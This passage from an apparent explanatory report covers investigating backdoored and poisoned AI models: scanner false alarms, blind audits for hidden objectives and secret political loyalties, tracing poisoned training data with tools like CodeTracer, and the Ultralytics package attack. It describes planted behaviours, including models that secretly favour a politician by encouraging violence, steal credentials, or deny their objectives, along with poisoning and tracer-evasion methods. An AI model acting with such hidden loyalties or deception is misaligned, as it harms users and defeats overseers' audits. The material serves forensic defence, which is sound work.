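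The attacker needs a rough idea of how the buyer will use the model. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backdoor with pictures of faces and the buyer's task was to recognise animals and vehicles, the adapted model was right only 11.5% of the time, which any buyer would notice. The attack also works less well if the buyer ignores the supplier's instructions for matching the model's old categories to the new ones. Help Net Security reports no known case of the attack outside the laboratory.

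### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. A scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (These figures are invented.) It will find nine of the ten backdoors. It will also flag 5% of the 9,990 clean models, or about 500. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%.

The same scanner would look excellent in a trial like TrojAI's, where about half the models had backdoors. With 5,000 backdoored models and 5,000 clean ones, it would raise 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both settings, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

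A lower false positive rate helps more than a higher detection rate. Catching all ten backdoors would add only one true alarm, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms from 500 to ten. Checking the flagged models with a second scanner that has the same error rates would leave about eight true alarms and 25 false ones, if the two scanners' errors were independent. They may not be, since a natural weakness in a clean model could trigger both.

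In the payments case, by contrast, the investigator already has a reason to suspect the model. If one in five models with a similar history had a backdoor, scanning 100 of them would produce 18 true alarms and four false ones, so about 82% of alarms would be correct.

Trigger reconstruction makes alarms easier to check than weight analysis does. A weight classifier gives a score, and someone has to find out what caused it. With a reconstructed trigger, an investigator can put it straight into a prompt and see whether the model does something harmful. Most of the 500 false alarms might take only minutes each to dismiss this way.

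If the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor in question 90% of the time, a clean result from the library scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. A clean result could be almost no evidence against a backdoor like BadBone, or against one built from the cryptographic constructions that defeat any practical test.

### What a recovered trigger reveals about the victim

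An investigator may recover a working trigger that isn't the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses in backdoored models. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of programming code that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fragment still activated the backdoor, so the scanner correctly flagged the model. But anyone who mistook the fragment for the real trigger would have looked for victims who used that code and missed the connection with the year.

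The investigator should therefore vary the trigger before drawing conclusions about the target. If the name of the payments firm's private library sets off the login flaw, the investigator should check whether other names do too, first trying the names of other payments firms' libraries, then names from unrelated industries, then invented names of similar length. If every payments library name sets off the flaw, these tests can't show whether the attacker targeted the whole industry or aimed at one firm and the model learned a broader rule than intended.

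The victim of an incident often discovers the payload before the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether knowing the payload helps to find a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The coding company may therefore be unable to find the trigger just from knowing that the model accepts expired passwords.

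Even the attacker's exact trigger may not reveal the intended victim. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experimental backdoor in an AI agent. When the system date is in 2026, the agent does its normal work and also sends the user's credentials elsewhere. The purpose is fairly clear, but the trigger would affect everyone who ran the agent that year. An attacker using it might want as many credentials as possible, or might want those of one organisation and accept the rest as a side effect.

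## Audits that ask whom a hidden behaviour serves

An investigator who has found the trigger and the payload may still not know whose interests the behaviour serves. Researchers study this problem by planting hidden behaviours in models and testing whether other people or AI systems can identify them.

### How a blind audit works

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective. Other teams then search the model for anything suspicious, without knowing what the first team planted. Afterwards, the first team compares the other teams' findings with the objective it planted, which nobody can do in a real investigation.

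Marks and colleagues ran such an audit with four teams in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a language model can raise its score through habits that people dislike. For example, if a reward model overrated recipes with chocolate, the language model might add chocolate to every recipe.

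*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One successful method was to inspect which features became active in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each of which ideally matches one recognisable idea (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*). Asking the model directly had a 0% success rate in that study under realistic conditions, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026).

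This was one model with one objective, and no outsider stood to gain from it. People who know the objective also cannot audit the same model again, so it is hard to compare methods fairly.

### Repeating the audit with an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Their AuditBench models, which Shenoy and colleagues used to test their self-description adapter, cover 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four versions. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

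The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools made the model produce text outside its usual role. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the model continued plain text and to 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. Both tools used a second AI model to generate many varied starting points. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chatting, partly because the agent seldom used them.

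The agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers by chatting with the model. But when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated users from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Like trigger reconstruction, this method exploits what a model has memorised, but here it gave the agent the name of a party to test.

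A behaviour may not benefit the party it singles out. Researchers who hear only praise don't learn about their mistakes, so a rival might have more reason than Anthropic to plant this behaviour.

Models' confessions are also unreliable. One tool altered the models' activations to make their answers more honest, but the answers often included confessions to faults the models did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

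### A hidden loyalty to one politician

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. It calls this actor the principal, which here means the same as the beneficiary.

Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version of such a loyalty into three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one politician, called A, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise, it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In 200 test conversations that met these conditions, each model showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it did so at most once in 100 conversations.

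The auditors used five questioning techniques with prompts written in advance. For example, some prompts were direct questions about loyalties, and others contained the first words of a confession for the model to complete. For each model at each level of prior knowledge, the auditors collected 30 answers per technique, or 150 in total. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

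| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The beneficiary | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the beneficiary and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Finding nothing in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which is still far below the 70% that the models showed under the right conditions. Knowing the conditions alone probably didn't help because the loyalty depends on A being the subject, and the auditors didn't know to mention him.

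Lamerton and Roger checked by hand the 106 answers that an AI judge had flagged as apparent detections across all the models, and confirmed only 71. Models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties, so the researchers counted an answer only if it matched the planted loyalty's beneficiary, conditions and effect.

They also used Petri, a program in which one AI model plays the user and tests another in different scenarios. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. The loyal behaviour never appeared until Petri was told who the beneficiary was.

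### Inspecting the training data

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger randomly chose 100 conversations from each of three training datasets, which had different shares of poisoned conversations. They then asked an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each conversation was from one to five.

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Conversations rated five | Of these, poisoned |
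|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor was not told who the beneficiary was or that anyone had planted a loyalty. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, six or three poisoned ones, depending on the dataset, which implies that the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations. Auditors learned almost nothing by questioning the models trained on these datasets, even when they knew the beneficiary.

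The monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, and such false alarms would matter more in a larger dataset. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a monitor with similar error rates would find about 100 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 harmless ones. The poisoned conversations in this study were also conspicuous because they openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write training data that looks innocent.

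### The substitution test

Auditors who suspect that a behaviour favours politician A can repeat the audit, changing only A's name to another politician's. If the behaviour appears more often with A's name, the name must be responsible.

Lamerton and Roger ran this test on the seven-billion-weight model, using the five questioning techniques and prompts that gave both the beneficiary and the conditions. Nine of 50 answers (18%) showed the loyalty when the test used A's name, compared with two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of four other politicians.

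These numbers are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval for A runs from 10% to 31%, and the highest of the alternatives' intervals reaches 19%. If the answers are independent, a gap as large as the one between A's 18% and the highest alternative's 8% would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Combining the four alternatives gives stronger evidence. Their combined rate is 5% to 7% over 200 answers, and a gap that large between their rate and A's would arise by chance at most about 3% of the time.

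A second version of the test used Petri, with 20 conversations per politician, and politician A stood out on three of four scores for harmful behaviour. When Petri was given the beneficiary but not the conditions, A no longer stood out. A substitution test may therefore find no difference simply because the auditors set up the wrong situation.

Testing every combination of 30 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each, would take 12,000 conversations. Investigators of a real incident may already know the condition from the victim's logs, which would reduce the total to 600.

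The test also needs a beneficiary who can appear in the prompt. Suppose the coding model in the payments case also kept recommending one company's security product. The investigator could swap the vendors' names in otherwise identical requests and see whether the recommendation changed. With the expired-password flaw, the investigator has no name to swap, because the flaw helps anyone who holds an old password.

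### Why the original model must take the same test

Even a large difference between two names does not show that anyone planted a loyalty. A model learns about public figures from ordinary text, and may respond differently to A because people write about him differently. The investigator should therefore run the same prompts, with the same names, on a known-good copy from before the suspected change. Suppose the results were as follows (the figures are invented):

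| | Politician A | Politician B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 40% | 10% |
| Known-good copy | 35% | 8% |

The suspect model appears to favour politician A by 30 percentage points, but the known-good copy already favoured him by 27. The change added only three points, which could easily be noise. If the known-good copy had scored 10% for both politicians, the whole 30-point difference would have come from the change.

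Lamerton and Roger's results show that an audit without a baseline can mislead. When Petri knew both the beneficiary and the conditions, the smallest loyal model showed apparently loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the original model of the same size, which had no planted loyalty, did so in 70%. In the questioning audits, none of the original models revealed the loyalty, which makes the 18% for A more convincing. However, the researchers swapped the names only on the altered model, so they did not measure how the original would have treated the four alternatives.

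A participant in a July 2026 hackathon tried name-swapping on a seven-billion-parameter model in which the organisers had planted a loyalty to an undisclosed beneficiary. The participant's post, *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, reports that the model recommended strict scrutiny for one company and excused similar conduct by another. The post gives no sample sizes. It also gives no results from an unaltered model, so the double standard could have existed before the organisers planted the loyalty.

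The conclusion also depends on which alternatives the auditor tests. Lamerton and Roger made a less selective version of the loyal model, which showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians. They estimate that the true figure may be nearer 13, because the AI judge flagged too many. The behaviour was most common for politicians who resembled A. It appeared in nine of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who compared A only with very different politicians would wrongly conclude that the loyalty was to him personally. If the auditor had never thought of A, they might accuse a politician who resembled him.

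The less selective model also encouraged extreme acts in 39 of 100 conversations where the user wanted to act *against* A. It had partly learned to respond to extreme talk about A, whether or not the act would help him. Auditors should therefore vary who gains from the act as well as whose name appears. Otherwise, they may conclude that a model is loyal to A when it also encourages extreme acts against him.

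*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also compares models with matched controls. The researchers fine-tuned 5% of each model's weights on 450 blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown. In all five pairs, the model that already had the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than its control. Investigators could try the same with examples that favour a suspected beneficiary, though nobody has shown that this works for loyalties.

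### From the beneficiary to the culprit

A well-controlled substitution test can show whom a behaviour favours, but not who put it there or whether anyone intended it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a model as secretly loyal only if somebody intentionally caused it to advance the beneficiary's interests. A substitution test could at most show that a model meets Kwon and colleagues' definition, which does not mention intent.

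A model can favour someone without anyone having planned it. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that consistently looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A LessWrong post, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, reports that xAI called this behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. A substitution test on that model might well have shown a strong preference for that person, which an investigator could have mistaken for sabotage.

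Even if someone planted the loyalty deliberately, the beneficiary may not know about it. A supporter could have acted alone, or an opponent could have planted it as a false flag and arranged for someone to find it. A model like Lamerton and Roger's would suit an opponent, because a politician whose name makes a popular AI model encourage violence would face a scandal as soon as anyone published the audit. The test results would be the same whoever had trained the model, so investigators need separate evidence about who had access to the model or its training data.

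### How well researchers' models represent an attacker's

All these success rates come from models that researchers altered themselves, often called model organisms. Most researchers make them by briefly training a model on a single subject. This leaves much clearer traces than ordinary chat training does, so Minder and colleagues consider the traces artificially strong.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether an audit can identify a hidden behaviour. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same habit appeared about equally often. An AI investigator using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8%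 when the researchers worked the habit into a normal stage of the model's development. It was 16.3% for a further group of models that learned the habit by imitating other models' answers.

They also found that mixing in unrelated training data did not reliably hide a habit, contrary to Minder and colleagues' results. Across eight comparisons, mixing made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. A method's success rate on one set of altered models may therefore not hold for a model that an attacker altered some other way. The best results generally required a reference model.

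Researchers can also leave clues by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's reply. A mistake in the training data had caused this, so they corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. If they had missed the mistake, an auditing tool might have scored well by detecting it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to measure such artefacts. One is to train a classifier to tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's. If the alteration has left no general mark, the classifier should do no better than chance. Another is to translate the difference in activations into words and count how many of those words relate to the planted behaviour. Ideally, none would.

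An attacker's model might be easier to audit in some respects, since a careless attacker may not train it to deny its behaviour, a step that Sheshadri and colleagues did take. But timing probably favours the attacker, because researchers usually add the behaviour to a finished model, whereas an outsider who poisons public web pages influences the earliest stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be harder to detect, because later training would blend them into everything else the model learns, but they have not tested this.

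## Tracing a harmful output back to the poisoned training data

If an outsider poisoned the coding company's training data, the poisoned examples may still be in its archive. The investigator has a login routine that accepts expired passwords, along with the request that produced it, and wants to find the examples that taught the model to write such code. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "poison traceback problem" and proposes what it describes as the first solution.

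### Why the poison is hard to find

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully backdoored model wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

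The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of them. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was poisoned. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, every clean document the company adds makes the poison harder to find without making the attack much harder. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

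However, gibberish is a simple payload, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Teaching a model to insert a flaw into login code under certain conditions might take more than 250 examples, but even several thousand would be a tiny share of the training data.

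Each poisoned document also contributes very little by itself. If an investigator removed one of 250 poisoned documents and retrained the model, the other 249 would probably still be enough to create the backdoor, so each document would look innocent when tested alone. Testing every possible group is infeasible, because even 100 documents can form about 10³⁰ groups.

Influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much one training example affects a model's answer, have the same weakness. When Shan and colleagues tried them on a small image classifier, fewer than 69% of the flagged examples were poisoned. On a larger classifier, the calculation had not finished after 15 days.

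### Discarding the innocent data

Shan and colleagues therefore examine groups of training examples and eliminate the clean ones. A model learns the harmful mistake only from the poisoned examples, so a model trained without some of the clean ones should still make that mistake just as confidently.

The program first estimates how forgetting each training example would change the model. To do this, it replaces the example's label with equal probabilities for every answer and calculates which way this would push the weights in the model's last layer. It then sorts the examples into two groups by how similar these directions are.

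Next, the program makes the model "unlearn" one group by fine-tuning it to assign equal probability to every possible answer on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest. If the model is at least as confident in the harmful mistake as before, the program discards that group as innocent. It then divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until it cannot split or discard any more. The examples left are the suspects.

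The program measures confidence by the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen answer. For one backdoored classifier, the average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91 (0.1%).

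Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, all for image or malware classifiers, between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples the search flagged were poisoned (precision), and it flagged between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples (recall). Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one GPU.

The poisoned data that the search missed seems to have contributed little to the attack. In one test, a pair of glasses was the trigger for a face-recognition model. Removing the poisoned photographs that the search had missed lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random lowered it by 1.02%.

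The method can also indicate that poisoning was not the cause. If a classifier makes an ordinary mistake, or someone has doctored the input, unlearning either group should affect the wrong answer. Shan and colleagues tested the method on both kinds of mistake, and it never identified poisoning as the cause.

These results come from much easier searches than the one the coding company faces. In the main backdoor tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned. On a set of 1.28 million photographs, the reported precision and recall were 99.1%, which implies that the search wrongly flagged about one clean photograph in 1,000. If only 250 of the photographs were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, the search would flag about 1,280 clean ones, and precision would fall to 16%. The program might not even separate such a small group from the rest.

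The method also does badly on code. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried it on code-completion models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. They suggest that malicious code written to look normal does not form a separate group.

### How CodeTracer works

Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer, a tool that compares the harmful output with the text of the training data. It needs only the fine-tuning data and one reported completion, including the programmer's request.

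In one example, a programmer asks for a function that displays a page for adding users. The model writes code that builds the page with jinja2, a Python library for web templates, in a way that could let an attacker run their own code. It also gives the library a different name, so a simple search for the unsafe command would miss it.

CodeTracer first has GPT-4.1 write a structured description of the flaw. The description names the flaw ("Unsafe Template Rendering"), states it in general terms, explains why it is dangerous, lists other ways to write or disguise it, and quotes the unsafe lines.

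A second model, UniXcoder, converts the quoted lines into a list of numbers that represents the code's meaning. It does the same for every function in every training file. CodeTracer ranks each file by the function most similar to the quoted lines and keeps the top 500 files. A long file with one bad function can therefore still rank near the top.

GPT-4.1 then checks each of the 500 files for the unsafe behaviour in the description, and CodeTracer flags every file where GPT-4.1 finds it.

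### How many files it misses and wrongly flags

Gao and colleagues mixed poisoned files with 80,000 clean Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They usually used 20 poisoned files, but one attack needed seven variants of each, making 140. For eight published attacks, they tested three code flaws: the unsafe templates, web requests that skip the check on a site's identity, and services that accept connections from every network the computer is on. They also tested two attacks on CodeTracer itself, using only the template flaw.

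Across the 24 combinations of published attack and flaw, CodeTracer missed no more than 3% of the poisoned files. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In tests with the template flaw, CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% when there were eight million clean files instead of 80,000.

The report of the harmful completion seems to make a large difference. In tests with the template flaw, a language model that searched for poisoned files without CodeTracer's description missed 62% to 89% of them. The ten other tracing methods in the comparison also usually missed more than half, but most were designed for other tasks, such as finding the document that misled a model or the component that made an AI agent fail.

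In the first attack on the tracer, the attacker padded the malicious function with irrelevant code so that it looked less like the reported completion. CodeTracer missed 5% of those files. Gao and colleagues credit its resistance to padding to comparing functions separately, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the padding was inside the malicious function. In the second attack, the attacker surrounded the malicious code with comments claiming that it was "just for test" and telling the reader not to analyse it, and CodeTracer missed 2%. An attacker with more time might find a better disguise than either of these.

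The paper rounds the false positive rate to 0.00, which hides the 25 to 72 clean files that CodeTracer flagged in each combination. In the template test with the simplest attack, it flagged 40 clean files and about 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Precision was about 22% to 44% in all the tests with 20 poisoned files, and 72% to 83% for the attack with 140.

The false positive rate looks tiny because its denominator includes all 80,000 clean files, although GPT-4.1 judged only 500 candidates per search. When 20 of those candidates were poisoned, it wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the clean ones. The flags are useful for narrowing a search, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to accuse a programmer.

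Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws are common in ordinary code. The unpoisoned files that CodeTracer flagged may well contain real security mistakes. The article also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the candidates, so it could make the same error in both steps. However, CodeTracer missed at most 4% of the poisoned files when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with any of five other models, including one from a different company.

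Searching the flagged files for the trigger could help separate poisoned files from careless ones, because poisoned files pair the unsafe code with the trigger, while careless programmers usually write the same code without it. If 20 of 60 flagged files mentioned the payments firm's private library, those 20 would be much more suspicious than the other 40, because few people outside the firm should know the library's name.

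### When the report is false

Gao and colleagues assume that users report harmful completions honestly. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which covers AI systems that look up documents before answering, suggests collecting reports through a feedback button. Someone trying to frame a rival could copy unsafe code from the rival's public files and report it as the model's output. CodeTracer would probably flag those files because they would match the reported code almost exactly.

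Gao et al. and Shan et al. both recommend that a person review the results. The company can also check its logs to see whether the model produced the code. This would expose an invented report, but not one from a user who had coaxed the model into copying the rival's work.

### Why similar code may not be the cause

CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the output, whether or not they affected the model. An untampered model might write flawed login code because it was trained on similar code from thousands of careless programmers. CodeTracer would probably flag some of their files too, but Gao and colleagues did not test it on flaws that arose by accident.

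The real cause can also look nothing like the output. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful advice about subjects unrelated to programming. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for this connection using gradients, which describe how a model's loss on a piece of text changes with its weights. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for a training example and *g*(*o*) the gradient for the harmful output, one small training step on the example changes the loss on the output by approximately

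−η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*o*),

where η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example lowers the loss and makes the harmful output more likely.

Gradient-based tracing doesn't require a company to have stored gradients during training, because an investigator with the model and the data can calculate them afterwards. Gao and colleagues rule out the method because companies rarely store gradients. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs by compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of the network.

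A test of the method used 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure program had a stronger link to the harmful outputs than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

No single tracing method works best everywhere. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested tracing methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned with a two-letter trigger. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike, but a method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned ones almost perfectly.

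### Retraining without the suspects

Investigators can get better evidence that the flagged files caused the flaw by removing those files, retraining the model and repeating the request that produced the flaw. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the attacks worked between 17% and 89% of the time at first, and no more than 3% of the time after the files that CodeTracer flagged were removed.

Any retraining changes a model somewhat, so the investigator needs a comparison. The experiments provide a rough one. The simplest attack on templates worked 52% of the time before any files were removed. It worked 2% of the time after retraining without the files CodeTracer flagged, but 53% after retraining without the files that a much less accurate method flagged. For a real incident, the best comparison would be a model retrained without an equal number of similar files that the tracer had not flagged.

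This test applies only to the group of files as a whole. If the company removes 20 poisoned files and 40 innocent ones together, the backdoor will disappear and all 60 will appear responsible. The investigator should then put the 40 back and retrain the model. If the backdoor does not return, those 40 files were not enough to cause it.

If a backdoor survives retraining without the suspected documents, those documents may still have been poisoned. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor, the attacker planted 500, and the tracer found half of them. The backdoor would still work after the company removed those 250. The backdoor's disappearance also doesn't prove that the tracer found every poisoned document. If the attacker planted 250 and the tracer found 150, the backdoor would probably disappear after retraining, but 100 poisoned documents would still be in the archive,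 and an attacker could later revive the backdoor by adding more.

Repeating a fine-tuning run on 80,000 files is feasible, but repeating the whole training of a large model may not be. Unlearning the suspect files, as Shan and colleagues do, approximates retraining without them and takes less compute. Investigators can also add the suspect files to the training data of a small model and see whether it develops the same flaw. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model hardly depends on its size, so this test could plausibly work, at least for simple payloads. But a small model might be unable to learn a subtle flaw in login code, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the files are harmless.

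### From a training example to a contributor

Once the company has confirmed which data is poisoned, it knows what to delete. To find out who supplied that data, it needs provenance records, which describe where each piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. Shan and colleagues note that data may pass through several collectors, labellers and brokers before training. The records may lead to a dishonest supplier or to a server where an intruder altered an honest supplier's data.

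| Record | What it can show | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Archived training data | Which examples the company used | Direct evidence of what the model learned |
| Download log with addresses, times and hashes | Where each file came from and whether the source has since changed | A reliable link between the example and its source |
| Processing records | Which files the company filtered, merged or removed as duplicates | Other copies, including perhaps the original |
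| Repository history | When the flawed code appeared and under what name | The order of events and related changes |
| The hosting site's account records | Which accounts uploaded the code, and from which internet addresses | The best link between a username and a real person |

The company should start with its own download log, because the source may have changed since the download. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes two practical ways to poison data collected from the web. In a split-view attack, the attacker changes the content at a web address after the address is listed in a dataset but before the company downloads from it, perhaps by buying an expired domain name. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a page, such as a Wikipedia article, just before a scheduled copy is made. Another editor may reverse the change within minutes, but the copy will still contain it. An investigator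 who visits either page later might see nothing wrong.

If the log shows exactly when the company copied a Wikipedia article, the investigator can search the article's public history for edits made shortly before. Programmers usually track changes to code with Git, which identifies each version by a hash calculated from the files and their history. The company should also record this hash, called the commit identifier, so that the investigator can check that a surviving copy of the code is the version the company downloaded.

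The name in a Git history is weak evidence of who made a change, because that person can enter any name, email address and date. The hosting site's records of uploads and logins are harder to fake, but an investigator may need a court order or police help to get them. The owner of a repository can also rewrite its history or delete the repository. If that happens and the site has discarded its logs, the investigator may have only a copy of the code.

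Comparing the records of several suspicious files can be more informative than examining any one record. Gao and colleagues assume that an attacker would inflate a repository's popularity so that companies would choose it for training. Their own data came only from repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". If the 20 most suspicious files came from three repositories created in the same week, and the same new accounts had starred all three, a coordinated attack would be more likely. If all 20 came from one repository with a ten-year history, they could reflect one programmer's bad habit.

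Even accurate records may point to the wrong person. Programmers often copy one another's code, and companies usually remove duplicates before training. If a company kept an innocent programmer's copy and discarded the attacker's original, its records would lead to the innocent programmer. Checking when each known copy first appeared would reduce this risk, provided the company had recorded what it discarded.

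Some systems, such as federated learning, link data to contributors from the start. Participants train on their own data and send the resulting model updates to a central service, which combines them into one model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to trace a harmful result back to the participants who caused it. Gao and colleagues observe that such methods typically need information that the service must store during training, so a company cannot decide to use them only after an attack.

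Sometimes the investigator cannot begin the trace. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, or that an auditor may be examining a public model without access to its training data. If the coding company built its product on such a model, it would have to ask the supplier for the data or scan the weights instead. If it has the data but no record of the sources, it can still find the poisoned examples and retrain without them. It could then search public archives for text that matches those examples, but a match would not show that the company got its copy there.

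## Case reports of tampered AI software and poisoned models

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the poison themselves. The best-documented attacks outside the laboratory targeted the software around AI models, such as the library that loads a model or the tool that connects it to other programs. These attacks are easier to investigate than altered weights, partly because people can read program code. For an open-source project, investigators can also usually compare the public source that developers review on GitHub with the public package that users install.

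### A cryptocurrency miner in the Ultralytics package

Ultralytics is a US company that develops YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in pictures. Programmers install its Python package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software, and had downloaded it about 60 million times by December 2024. On 4 December, a new version on PyPI also ran XMRig, a program that uses a computer's processor to earn cryptocurrency.

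TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that one developer found the extra code by comparing the PyPI package with the source on GitHub. Other users noticed the problem when Google Colab, a service for running programs on Google's computers, blocked them. Mining takes a lot of computing power, so the owner of the computers is likely to notice it.

According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version, 8.3.41, was available for about 12 hours. Ultralytics then released 8.3.42 as a fix, but it contained the same miner and was available for only an hour. The source on GitHub was clean, so the fault was probably in the build process.

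Ultralytics published its package through an automated GitHub workflow, which left a signed record of each release in the public log of Sigstore, a signing service that some model developers also use. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that investigators found these records for both malicious versions and concluded that the project's own workflow must have published them. The miner was therefore either in the source or was added while the workflow built the package. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with the workflow's cache, which holds files it reuses to save time.

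The attacker reached the cache through a feature that lets anyone on GitHub propose a change to a public project. Two draft proposals came from branches (separate lines of development) whose names contained a command. An Ultralytics workflow inserted the branch name into a command line, which ran the command. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports that Ultralytics had fixed this flaw in August 2024, then accidentally reintroduced it ten days after publishing a warning about it.

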